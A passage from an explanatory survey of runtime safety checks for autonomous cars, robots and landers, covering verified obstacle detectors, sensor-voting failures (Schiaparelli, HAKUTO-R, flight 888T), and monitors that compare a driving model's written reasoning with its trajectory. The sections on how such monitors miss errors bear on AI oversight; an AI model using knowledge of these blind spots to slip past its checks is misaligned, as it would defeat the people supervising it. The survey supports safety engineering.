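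Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the safety layer compares the two lists. It applies the brakes if its own list includes an obstacle that the mission layer missed and that the car could hit before stopping.

To prove when this works, the researchers had to know which obstacles the algorithm is certain to find. A rotating LiDAR has a stack of beams at fixed angles, and the gaps between them widen with distance, so a low obstacle far away may be hit by only one beam or none. Depth Clustering moves up each column of measured points and calculates the slope from one point to the next. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than 10°, the algorithm classifies the upper point as part of an obstacle.

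A vertical obstacle is always detected if two beams hit it, because the slope must rise from 0° to 90° in two steps. At least one of those steps is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how high it hits and how far away the last ground point is.

From this geometry, Bansal and colleagues calculate the lowest obstacle that the algorithm is sure to detect at each distance. They then fit a straight line that never falls below these heights. This gives a simple condition under which the algorithm is sure to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

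y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the LiDAR, its position on the car and the algorithm's settings. If k is 0.03 and b is 0.15 m, the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 0.75 m high within 20 m, but one 0.45 m high only within 10 m.

The condition leads to a speed limit. Let D be the distance at which detection is certain, minus a small safety margin. During the computing delay L, the car travels vL, and braking at a rate a takes another v²/2a. The sum must not exceed D, so the highest safe speed is:

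v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For their simulated car, the researchers assumed braking at 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 m high, about the height of the back of a saloon car. These values gave a maximum safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed implies a D of about 21 m, although the LiDAR has a range of 100 m. The safe speed therefore depends much more on the gaps between the beams than on their range.

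The assumed delay seems too short. In the paper's own measurements, the safety layer took up to 0.038 seconds to detect obstacles and up to 0.010 seconds to compare the lists and respond. These add up to a delay of 0.048 seconds, which lowers the limit to 17.4 m/s. The measurements leave out the wait for the next LiDAR scan, which would lower the limit further.

### Injecting faults into the planner

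To test the design, Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching another vehicle in its lane. They ran each combination of eight starting speeds (5 to 40 m/s), ten starting distances (10 to 100 m) and three setups ten times, for 2,400 runs in total. In the first setup, the mission layer drove alone. In the second, the car braked fully from the start, the best any check could achieve. In the third, the researchers removed the vehicle ahead from the mission layer's detections and left the safety layer to respond.

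At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the safety layer had the same outcomes with injected faults as immediate full braking. Some collisions were still unavoidable because, for example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and no check can prevent it from hitting an obstacle 10 m away. Above 17.71 m/s, the safety layer had more collisions than immediate braking, but it often still stopped the car because the algorithm can detect some obstacles earlier than the proof guarantees.

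The researchers also ran the algorithm on real recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars. They chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random and found 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk and were far enough away for the algorithm to work. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these 163 by hand and attributed 153 to labels larger than the real object and ten to a single vehicle the algorithm had split in two, which left no misses. This is strong evidence for the geometry, although many of the labels show the same object in successive frames and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

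The guarantee holds only if the obstacle is stationary or moving away, is wide enough to catch a beam (about 17 cm at 75 m for Waymo's sensor), and has a LiDAR point on the ground in front of it. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. In haze, assuming typical values for how strongly it weakens a laser beam, the simulated LiDAR's range falls from 100 m to 10 m, and the speed limit falls from 17.7 to about 12 m/s. In dense fog the range is 1 m, so the beams no longer reach the ground and the guarantee doesn't hold at any speed.

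The comparison rule also limits what the design can catch. Once the mission layer's list contains an obstacle, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. In the paper's example, a deer jumps onto the road. Hitting the deer may be the right choice, for instance to avoid a worse collision with another car, and the safety layer can't evaluate that choice.

This makes it unclear whether Perception Simplex would have prevented the Tempe crash, one of the accidents that motivated it. Uber's system had detected an object more than five seconds before the impact. If that object had stayed in the list under any label, the safety layer would have counted it as detected and done nothing, but it could have braked if the software had dropped the object. The formal guarantee would not have applied in either case, because the pedestrian was moving across the road and 45 mph is above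 the maximum speed calculated for the simulated car.

### What the checker may borrow

Perception Simplex brakes for anything close to the vehicle's path because its safety layer has no information about lanes. A parked car in the next lane can make the vehicle stop. The learned layer does detect lanes, but safety standards normally forbid a verified checker from using unverifiable information.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out in *Synergistic Simplex* when the safety layer may, as an exception, use the output of another function in the driving software. They draw the software as a graph in which each node is a function, such as lane detection, and each arrow shows where information, and therefore a fault, can travel. Because the safety layer exists to catch faults in the obstacle detector, it may use a function's output only if no path of arrows leads between that function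 and the obstacle detector in either direction.

Lane detection meets this condition in their system, but a function that prepares images for the obstacle detector does not. A fault there could make the detector miss an obstacle and also corrupt the safety layer's input, which is the kind of failure the design is supposed to prevent. The researchers also exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector's output, because using them would create a loop that their proof can't handle.

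The proof compares the probability that a fault reaches the planner. Suppose a faulty lane detector misleads the planner 20% of the time, an uncaught fault in the obstacle detector misleads it 50% of the time, and a faulty lane detector corrupts the safety layer 50% of the time. The paper's formulas then give these probabilities of failure:

| Faulty function | Learned layer alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
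| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obstacle detector | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane detector | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 60% | 20% | 40% |

The guarantee covers only the top row, where the two designs are equal. If both functions fail, using the lane detector's output makes the system less safe than Perception Simplex. For instance, the lane detector may place an obstacle in the next lane when it is straight ahead, so the safety layer doesn't brake.

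How often both functions fail together is therefore crucial. The independence condition doesn't determine this, because it rules out a path from one function to the other but allows both to depend on the same source. In the researchers' test system, one end-to-end neural network produces both the lane and obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Low sun could spoil both at once without breaking the condition. Bansal and colleagues rightly reply that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe, because it may drift into oncoming traffic. But a car that drifts slightly and still brakes for obstacles is safer than one that also fails to brake.

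The safety layer also reads LiDAR data, so the system counts here as a separate model on the same sensors, with a checker simple enough to verify. A LiDAR fault could affect both layers, but the researchers assume that no sensor fails.

Using the lanes made the car much less cautious. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, only released the throttle for obstacles in neighbouring lanes, and ignored all others. In ten simulated runs past an undetected obstacle near the lane, Synergistic Simplex finished the route seven times and Perception Simplex once. Neither hit the obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned layer alone collided in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs stopped every time. These runs took place in clear daylight, with stationary obstacles and no other traffic.

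Synergistic Simplex also sends information in the other direction, much as Mehmed and colleagues do. If the safety layer rejects a plan, it sends the planner the position of the missed obstacle so the planner can try again. If the new plan passes the same test, the safety layer accepts it. Otherwise, it brakes the car. In a separate simulation with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes despite the obstacle in its lane. The researchers have not yet tested a single system that sends information in both directions.

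### When two sensing paths disagree

A monitor can also compare complete descriptions of the scene from two kinds of sensor and raise an alarm when they differ. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German car park. One neural network detected objects in camera images and another in LiDAR data. The monitor compared the class, distance and size of each object, but only within a "safe zone" around the car that grows with its speed and follows its steering. Without this restriction, harmless differences over distant objects would keep triggering alarms.

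The researchers stuck a poster of a car on a box and placed the box in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck. The LiDAR model received only a few scattered points and didn't classify the box as a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and the vehicle made an emergency stop.

Neither model was entirely right. There was no truck, but there was a box in the road, so stopping was sensible. The system could not tell from the disagreement alone which model to trust. Aslam and colleagues plan to resolve such cases by majority vote, which requires at least three models. Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes, and cameras and LiDAR miss some of the same objects.

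The same car had an anomaly monitor that used only the camera to look for unfamiliar scenes. It flagged a person lying on the road, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the system on that recording, the monitor accepted the scene and no longer triggered a stop, which left the ordinary driving software to avoid the person. This monitor would not help with an obstacle the camera can't detect. The full design includes a non-learned perception system to take over after an alarm, but the researchers did not test that handover. Both monitors passed their demonstrations, but a handful of staged scenes is too few to estimate how often they would raise false alarms or miss something.

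### Testing a prediction against physics

A system can also check a neural network's detection of an object against the raw sensor data the network used. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) applies this check to a network that estimates the position, size and heading of a nearby vehicle from a single radar measurement. An error in heading matters shortly before a crash, because it changes where the vehicle appears to be going.

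The test calculates the radar echoes that the vehicle predicted by the network should produce. Only the sides facing the radar should reflect strongly. The wheels should produce a spread of speeds, because the top of a rolling tyre moves forward at twice the vehicle's speed while the bottom is momentarily at rest. The test compares the positions, number and strength of the calculated echoes with those measured. It then turns the predicted vehicle in steps of 1°, up to 10° either way, and keeps the heading that fits best.

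On 1,192 test measurements, this reduced the average heading error from 3.5° to 2.8° and the share of errors of 5° or more from 23.7% to 15.9%. In one example, the best fit differed from the network's answer by 6°, and turning the predicted vehicle by that much visibly aligned it with the echoes.

But the physical model is not very precise. When Engert and colleagues gave it the true headings from another set of measurements, it still changed them by 3.35° on average. A correction of a few degrees is therefore weak evidence that the network was wrong, and the method is more useful for finding large errors. All the measurements were of the same vehicle, recorded indoors by a stationary radar.

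The test uses a different method from the network but the same radar data, so if a wall reflects the signal and creates a false echo, both receive it. A check with its own sensor could instead use a camera to estimate the vehicle's heading from its visible outline.

### Force sensing, fused or kept apart

A force sensor in the wrist is an obvious choice for a robot arm's second kind of sensor. A cloth pressed against a whiteboard and a cloth held 2 mm above it look almost identical in a camera image, but the force sensor can easily distinguish them.

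*MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds such a sensor to a world model. It predicts the images and forces of the next 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds, from recent images, recent forces and the planned actions. A small network then uses these predictions to estimate the probability of a problem, such as a jammed plug or a cloth losing contact. The researchers trained and tested it on 2,852 recordings of a real robot arm performing 18 tasks, including inserting plugs, wiping surfaces and pressing switches.

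To find out what the force sensor contributed, they trained versions without it. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.50.

| Inputs | Familiar tasks | New tasks | Wiping, familiar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.684 |
| Images and planned actions | 0.665 | 0.648 | 0.604 |
| Images, planned actions and force | 0.765 | 0.710 | 0.743 |

Adding only the planned actions made the results slightly worse, although they were essential in CheckVLA. In wiping, the same arm movement can be right or wrong depending on whether the cloth is touching the surface, so knowing the movement doesn't help much. Adding force data raised the score by 0.10 on familiar tasks and by 0.06 on new ones, after the researchers had adapted the model to the new tasks with ten recordings each. The gain was largest on the tasks where contact matters most, and force data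 made almost no difference on new tasks with hinged or sliding objects.

On familiar tasks, MAIA gave a sustained warning before 46% of the problems, typically 0.9 seconds ahead. The researchers also used MAIA to choose between plans. The policy π0.5 proposed eight action chunks at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk. Across 540 trials with each method, the success rate rose from 52.6% to 61.5%. On plug insertion tasks, the rate stayed at 63.3%, even though MAIA's predictions were most accurate there.

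The new sensor gives MAIA more information but not an independent check. A single network combines images and forces into one risk score, so a misleading image can lower the score even when the force readings are abnormal. A frozen camera or glare from a lamp could affect the policy and the monitor at the same time. Because there is only one score, developers also can't tell from an alarm whether the images and forces disagreed.

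A separate force check could run on a small processor that reads only the wrist sensor and stops the arm if the force exceeds 15 newtons. Errors in the camera images can't affect this check, and engineers can test it by pressing on the gripper with a known force. But it also can't use the images to detect that a cloth isn't reaching part of the board, and if a plug needs 20 newtons to go in, it will stop the arm every time. The planner could send the check the name of the current task so that it can raise its limit for the plug. If the planner then sent the wrong task, the check could let the arm press on a glass vase with the force meant for a plug.

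## Why can a self-check stay silent while the robot is wrong?

In 2005 the Mars rover Opportunity got stuck in a sand ripple called Purgatory. Its wheels turned enough to drive 50 m on open ground, but the churned-up tracks beside it were only 2 m long. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, explain that the rovers normally estimated their position from wheel turns and a measured heading. A monitor comparing the commanded distance with this estimate would have raised no alarm, because both would have been 50 m.

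### Errors that cancel

A predicted value is the true value plus some error, e_p, and a measured value is the true value plus another error, e_m. The residual is therefore:

γ = (truth + e_m) − (truth + e_p) = e_m − e_p

The true value cancels out, so the residual is only the difference between the prediction's error and the measurement's error. At Purgatory, both errors were about 48 m. If the delivery robot on the carpet checks its progress only with its wheel counters, both errors are 0.30 m. Lowering the alarm limit doesn't help, because two equal errors give a residual of zero, however large they are.

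Opportunity could already measure its real movement with *visual odometry*, which tracks features on the ground from one pair of camera images to the next and calculates how far the rover has moved. But each update took nearly three minutes on the rover's 20 MHz processor, so the team used it mainly on steep slopes and short drives. After Purgatory, they at first limited blind drives over sand to 5 m. The rover then drove a 20 cm test step with visual odometry switched on, and stopped if it had made too little progress. Maimone and colleagues report that these checks ended several drives before the wheels dug in, so driving could resume one Martian day later, compared with the 39 Martian days it had taken to get out of Purgatory.

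When the software found too few features to track, as could happen on smooth sand, it kept the position calculated from the wheels, so the original problem could return. The drivers therefore had to write commands that checked whether each visual update had succeeded. At Purgatory, the cameras tracked the rover's own wheel marks, which had enough texture.

### Rejecting a correct reading

Sometimes the comparison does show a mismatch, but the software blames the wrong side. Many Kalman filters use the residual test to discard outlying measurements. Suppose the delivery robot's estimate puts the wall 4.0 m away when it is really 5.0 m away, and the laser correctly reads 5.0 m. The filter assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 m for the estimate and 0.1 m for the laser:

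V = 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02

q = (5.0 − 4.0)² / 0.02 = 50

The limit is 6.63, so the filter rejects the reading and keeps its estimate of 4.0 m. After the robot drives 1 m, the estimate is 3.0 m, the laser reads 4.0 m, and q is 50 again. The filter rejects every later reading too, as long as its stated uncertainty stays at 0.1 m. A monitor that checks only accepted readings detects no error.

The filter's stated uncertainty should grow while it accepts no readings. Once the uncertainty reaches 0.38 m, the laser's readings pass the test. If the filter runs ten steps a second and each step adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.01 m, reaching that level takes 131 seconds. If the designers trusted their motion model more and chose 0.001 m, it takes 3.6 hours.

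Late data can start the same process. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that a delay can make a filter reject an otherwise accurate measurement, and that camera systems are especially prone to delays. At 1 m/s, a correct distance that arrives half a second late is off by 0.5 m, which gives a q of 12.5.

Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, call discarding outliers essential in the extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear systems, because a very large residual breaks the approximation behind the filter. They recommend that operators be able to force the filter to accept a type of measurement regardless of the test result. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) also recommends a command that resets the uncertainty without changing the estimate. If an operator resets the delivery robot's uncertainty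 to 1.0 m, q falls to 0.99, and the next laser reading moves the estimate from 4.0 to 4.99 m. Both remedies require somebody to notice the problem in time. According to the NASA bulletin, nobody has ever attributed a failure of the Apollo, Shuttle or robotic missions it covers to one of these filters.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because the lander's software rejected correct readings from a sensor. The lander calculated its altitude with an inertial measurement unit, which tracks motion using gyroscopes and accelerometers, and measured it with a laser rangefinder. SpaceNews reports that the two altitudes had converged before the lander crossed the rim of Atlas crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km.

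The rangefinder correctly measured the sudden increase in altitude, but this measurement differed from the estimated altitude by more than the software allowed, according to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023). The software therefore treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored its altitude readings from then on.

The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, with its estimated altitude at zero, but it was still about 5 km up. The cliff accounts for some 3 km of this error, and ispace's statement doesn't explain the rest. At 1 m/s, the lander would have needed 83 minutes to reach the ground, but it ran out of fuel, fell, and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

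ispace's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the filter was deliberately included to protect against a sensor hardware failure. If the rangefinder had really failed over a flat plain, the filter might have saved the mission. ispace had originally planned to land on such a plain, Lacus Somniorum, but changed the site after the critical design review in February 2021. Mehta writes in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on Atlas only a month before the launch in December 2022. ispace concluded that its landing simulations had not adequately included the terrain on the new route.

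### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's Mars test lander, Schiaparelli, crashed in October 2016 after a similar misjudgement. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the inquiry. When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its inertial unit could measure, and the unit raised a "saturation" flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, but it was actually swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165°, so it had the lander almost upside down.

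Schiaparelli's radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis. To get the altitude, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the lander's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine is about 1 when the lander hangs upright, but it is −0.97 for an estimated angle of 165°, which turns a true distance of 3.7 km into an altitude of −3.6 km.

The software compared the radar data with the inertial data, and this consistency check failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had planned for only one explanation, a radar fault. The lander could not land without radar, so the software used the radar data anyway, still combined with the wrong orientation. The calculated altitude was below ground, so the software released the parachute early. It fired the thrusters for three seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.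 The lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at roughly 150 m/s.

HAKUTO-R's software discarded a correct reading, while Schiaparelli's kept a correct reading but converted it into a wrong altitude. In both cases the comparison had detected a real problem. A residual doesn't show whether the prediction or the sensor is wrong, so the designers had to decide in advance which to suspect, and both teams chose the sensor.

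The inquiry also found that the engineers had expected the saturation flag to last 15 milliseconds. If it had, Schiaparelli would probably have landed, and probably no one would have noticed the weakness in the consistency check.

### Samples that agree on a mistake

Some self-checks sample a policy several times and treat disagreement among the samples as a warning. This measures how much the samples vary, so it can't detect an error they all share. Suppose a policy's estimate of a cup's position is off by 3 cm, and its proposed grasps vary around that wrong position with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. Ten samples will agree closely. Averaging them reduces the random error to about 0.06 cm but leaves the 3 cm error unchanged, so the gripper still misses the cup.

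*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested agreement between successive action chunks as a failure detector. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, failed in 51 of 500 runs on simulated tasks altered from its training conditions. Because failed runs tend to last longer, the test scored only the first five replanning steps of each run. The detector did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.524 (95% interval 0.430 to 0.622). A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the failures would also have flagged 84% of the successes.

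Drawing several samples from this policy would be even less useful. It always produces the same actions from the same input, so the samples would agree in every run, successful or not. The paper also reports that combining the policy's actions into a consensus worked worse than using its ordinary action.

Language-model agents show a weaker form of the problem. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same tasks. On one similarity score, pairs of successful attempts averaged 0.95 and pairs of failed attempts 0.40, so agreement was some evidence of success. But failed pairs averaged about 0.52 on a second score, which compares actions. One small model failed every attempt at 31 of 50 airline tasks, yet its actions on those tasks were about as consistent as on tasks it sometimes solved. Its consistency predicted success worse than chance.

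Disagreement can therefore be a useful warning even when agreement is poor evidence of success. This fits the CheckVLA result that policy uncertainty was low and world-model risk was high in nearly half of all failures.

### Explanations that match a bad plan

A planner can also produce a written explanation, which a monitor can compare with the plan. If a car's software outputs "change lane left" and a trajectory that turns into the kerb, the two don't match. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA driving model that outputs a short piece of reasoning and a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

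The study used 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from simulated scenes based on real drives. Annotators first judged the reasoning without seeing the trajectory. They called it reliable if it described the scene correctly, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. A third of the explanations failed this test, mostly because they misdescribed the scene. In one, the reason given was to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasoning about following another vehicle was reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasoning about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42.

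The annotators then judged whether each trajectory was safe and, where the reasoning was reliable, whether the trajectory carried it out.

| Reasoning | Trajectory matches the reasoning | Pairs | Unsafe trajectories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | No | 26 | 7 (27%) |
| Reliable | Yes | 74 | 2 (3%) |
| Unreliable | Not part of the test | 50 | 8 (16%) |

The share of unsafe trajectories rose from 3% to 27% when the trajectory didn't match the reasoning, so a mismatch was a real warning sign. But two unsafe trajectories carried out a sensible manoeuvre in a dangerous way. Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe trajectories with reliable reasoning from hazardous scenes, and five of these matched their reasoning. Even a perfect consistency monitor would miss such cases.

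The bottom row may be a bigger problem. In another example, the reasoning proposed moving left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. A trajectory that followed this reasoning would match it, and the cars could collide. Yu and colleagues left unreliable reasoning out of their monitor tests because a match with it is hard to interpret. A monitor on the road would first have to identify such reasoning, which people did by hand in this study. Eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the main set came with unreliable reasoning.

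When the reasoning was reliable, the best automatic monitor caught 21 of the 26 mismatches between reasoning and trajectory and wrongly flagged four matching pairs. It used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and the trajectory's position relative to the lane. As a safety alarm, it caught seven of the nine unsafe trajectories but also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. Two simple safety monitors that ignored the reasoning caught at most four of the nine. Comparing the reasoning with the trajectory is therefore useful, although there were only nine unsafe trajectories, and one annotator labelled most of the pairs alone.

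### Planners that grade their own plans

A language model can also check its own plan before the robot moves, but early results were discouraging. Stechly and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. Self-critique raised the share of correct plans from 40% to 55%, while feedback from a perfect checker raised it to 87%. On a version with disguised names for the actions, self-critique lowered the share from 4% to zero. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) summarises the published 2025 version of this work as showing that self-critique can make planning worse and that the gains come from a sound external verifier.

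Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a plan, then gave it the puzzle's rules and its own plan to check. For each action, it had to look up the preconditions, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. If it judged the plan wrong, it tried again, up to ten times. On puzzles with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 89.3% with a majority vote over five critiques. With a perfect checker, accuracy was 91.5%.

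The critique instructions mattered a great deal. On 1,000 puzzles with three to seven blocks, about 56% of the model's first plans were correct. The researchers then removed parts of the critique prompt one after another.

| Critique prompt | Correct plans after ten rounds |
| --- | --- |
| Rules, three-step procedure and request to verify each action | 79.5% |
| Without the rules | 74.4% |
| Also without the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
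| Also without the request to verify each action | 57.5% |

Asking the model only for a general verification of the plan brought almost no improvement. Most of the improvement came from having it work through the plan action by action, which is close to running a small simulation. Most of the remaining errors were wrong plans that the model accepted, and it very rarely rejected a correct one. Accepting a wrong plan is the worse error for a safety check, because the robot then carries out that plan.

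*VReAct* (2026), a pilot study of software agents, attributes a small model's weak verdicts to using the same model to act and judge. Both roles use the same tool outputs, so the judge is least reliable in the same cases as the actor. The paper suggests using a stronger model as the judge. This need not add much computation, since the judge runs once or twice per subtask while the acting model runs 7 to 13 times.

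Checking is also easier in Blocksworld than on a robot, because the puzzle supplies the exact starting state and the complete rules. A robot has to estimate the state from its sensors. If it mistakes a full cup for an empty one, a plan to turn the cup upside down and stack it can pass every precondition check, however carefully the model works through the steps.

### Failures that leave traces

A self-check can still catch an error that affects only one side of its comparison. For example, when a policy switches back and forth between two ways of grasping a cup, the monitors of Agia and of Huang and colleagues can detect the switch by comparing the new plan with the previous one, which the switch hasn't changed.

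To detect a stalled task, a self-check compares the time taken so far with the time successful runs usually take. To detect an unfamiliar scene, it compares what the robot sees with images from earlier successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports that FIPER, which raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the robot's actions are uncertain, still caught 91% of failures in its developers' tests. It gave far fewer false alarms than a rule that needed only one of these signs. The developers suggest using that more sensitive rule where a failure could directly endanger people.

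Each type of failure can also occur without leaving its usual trace.

| Failure | Usual trace | How the trace can be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erratic actions | Successive plans differ | The policy repeats the same wrong plan |
| Stalled progress | The estimate of remaining work stops falling | The policy's features resemble those of a task that is advancing |
| Unfamiliar scene | Image features lie far from stored ones | The encoder gives a new object the features of a familiar one |

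Errors can also produce impossible values, which software can check for without a new sensor. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several such checks for later landers. An altitude can't be negative, and it can't change from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. Schiaparelli's radar was also receiving echoes from the surface, so the lander could not have been upside down. The inquiry concluded that the lander might have landed with the equipment it had if its software had included such checks and a backup landing mode.

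HAKUTO-R's estimate eventually became implausible too, because the lander kept descending after its estimated altitude had reached zero. By then the lander may not have had enough fuel left to land from 5 km. A plausibility check on the distance driven would not have helped Opportunity, since 50 m is an ordinary drive for a rover.

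## How do checks with their own sensors fail?

When the delivery robot's laser reads 4.30 m and a separate ultrasonic check reads 4.00 m, the glass panel may have caused a false laser reading, or the ultrasonic sensor may have picked up an echo from a door handle. The disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor to trust.

A robot that can stop anywhere may not need to know which of two disagreeing distance sensors is wrong, because it can act on the shorter distance. An aircraft can't stop, and for many of its measurements neither the higher nor the lower reading is safe to assume. Designers therefore often add a third sensor and have the software follow the majority, which works as long as only one sensor is wrong.

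### Flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in France as XL Airways Germany flight 888T. The crew had to check the aircraft before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The A320 has three sensors that measure its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The wings stall if this angle gets too large, so the flight computers normally stop the pilots from raising it that far.

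Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering these sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight. The sensors stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, according to Albright (2016), which reproduces much of the French investigators' final report. Both had stuck at almost the same time and angle, and the aircraft's monitoring system gave no warning.

The crew then improvised a test of the stall protection at about 4,000 feet, although Airbus's manual specified 14,000. They reduced thrust and waited for the protection to engage, but the two frozen sensors prevented it from doing so. The cockpit display showed the speed at which the protection should engage, but the computers calculated this speed from the frozen angles, so it fell as the aircraft slowed. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the aircraft slowed from 167 to 99 knots before the third sensor,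 which still worked, triggered the stall warning.

By then, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to its full nose-up position. The captain applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The flight computers then switched to a simpler mode without automatic trim, and nobody adjusted the trim by hand. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board.

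Another check had detected the problem earlier. The A320 calculates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The two results no longer matched, so a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew didn't notice it.

### How the majority wins

David and Sartorius (2011) write in *Hands across the sea*, their account of the French investigation, that the protections failed because two sensors had stopped at identical values. The German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), describes the voting rule on the A321, a longer version of the same aircraft. The computers compare each of the three angles with the average of all three and reject any sensor whose angle differs from that average by more than a set threshold. Unless they have rejected sensor 1 or sensor 2, they use only those two in later calculations.

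Suppose the true angle rises to 16° while two sensors are stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°. If we ignore the computers' corrections for airflow around the fuselage, the average is 8.0°. The stuck sensors differ from it by 3.8° and 4.2°, and the working sensor differs by 8.0°. If two sensors are stuck at a and the third correctly reads b, the average is (2a + b)/3, so the working sensor is always twice as far from the average as each stuck one. If the gap keeps growing, the working sensor is the first to cross the threshold. Under this rule, sensor 3 could not have restored the protections on flight 888T, whether or not the computers had formally rejected it.

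In November 2014, the same kind of fault had the opposite effect on an A321 climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°, a normal angle for the climb. But the angle at which the protection engages falls as the aircraft flies faster, and it had dropped to 4.2°. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection engaged and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute later, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working.

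The pilots stopped the descent but had to keep pulling back on the controls. A fault message appeared for sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew did so, but it made no difference. The technicians then compared the three angles and suspected that the other two sensors had frozen. When the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, almost an hour after the trouble began, the protection shut down and the aircraft handled normally again. Airbus later told crews to respond to this fault by switching off two of the three units.

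Faults can also affect all three channels at different times. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, investigated a flight on which blocked drain holes had let water collect in the airspeed probes. All three airspeed systems gave wrong readings at various times during take-off and climb. The aircraft's software detected the disagreement and produced an alert, but the screen initially had no room to display it.

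### Locating a fault with many tests

A larger system can compare many outputs, and the pattern of disagreements may reveal the faulty one. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) develop this idea for self-driving cars in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*. They list the ways each part of the perception software can fail, then connect each failure to the tests it could affect. They call the resulting network a *diagnostic graph* and the set of test results at a given moment a *syndrome*.

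Suppose the delivery robot estimates its distance from the wall separately with a laser, an ultrasonic sensor and a camera, and compares every pair. A comparison passes if both estimates are right and fails if only one is. If both are wrong, it passes only if their errors match.

| What is wrong | Laser and ultrasonic | Laser and camera | Ultrasonic and camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | pass | pass | pass |
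| Laser | fail | fail | pass |
| Ultrasonic sensor | fail | pass | fail |
| Camera | pass | fail | fail |
| Ultrasonic sensor and camera, same error | fail | fail | pass |
| All three, same error | pass | pass | pass |

If at most one sensor is wrong, each fault produces a different pattern of test results, called a syndrome. But a faulty laser produces the same syndrome as an ultrasonic sensor and a camera that share an error. One of Antonante and colleagues' algorithms picks the smallest set of faults that explains the results, so it would identify the laser as faulty in both cases. On flight 888T, it would have identified the working sensor as faulty.

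The *diagnosability* of a system is the largest number of simultaneous faults that its tests can always identify. Antonante and colleagues adapted the concept from research on computers with many processors. If all the sensors measure the same quantity and the software compares every pair, identifying k faults requires at least 2k + 1 sensors, so one fault requires three and two faults require five. With only 2k sensors, half of them could share an error, and the comparisons would give the same results whichever half was wrong. Adding one more sensor ensures that the correct sensors always form the largest group that agrees.

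Extra outputs help less if they depend on one another. In one of the paper's examples, a car has a list of obstacles from its LiDAR, another from its camera, and a third from a program that fuses the two. One test compares the LiDAR list with the camera list, and another compares the camera list with the fused list. If the camera misses a cyclist and the fused list repeats the error, the first test fails and the second passes. The results would be the same if only the LiDAR list were wrong, so they don't show which sensor failed.

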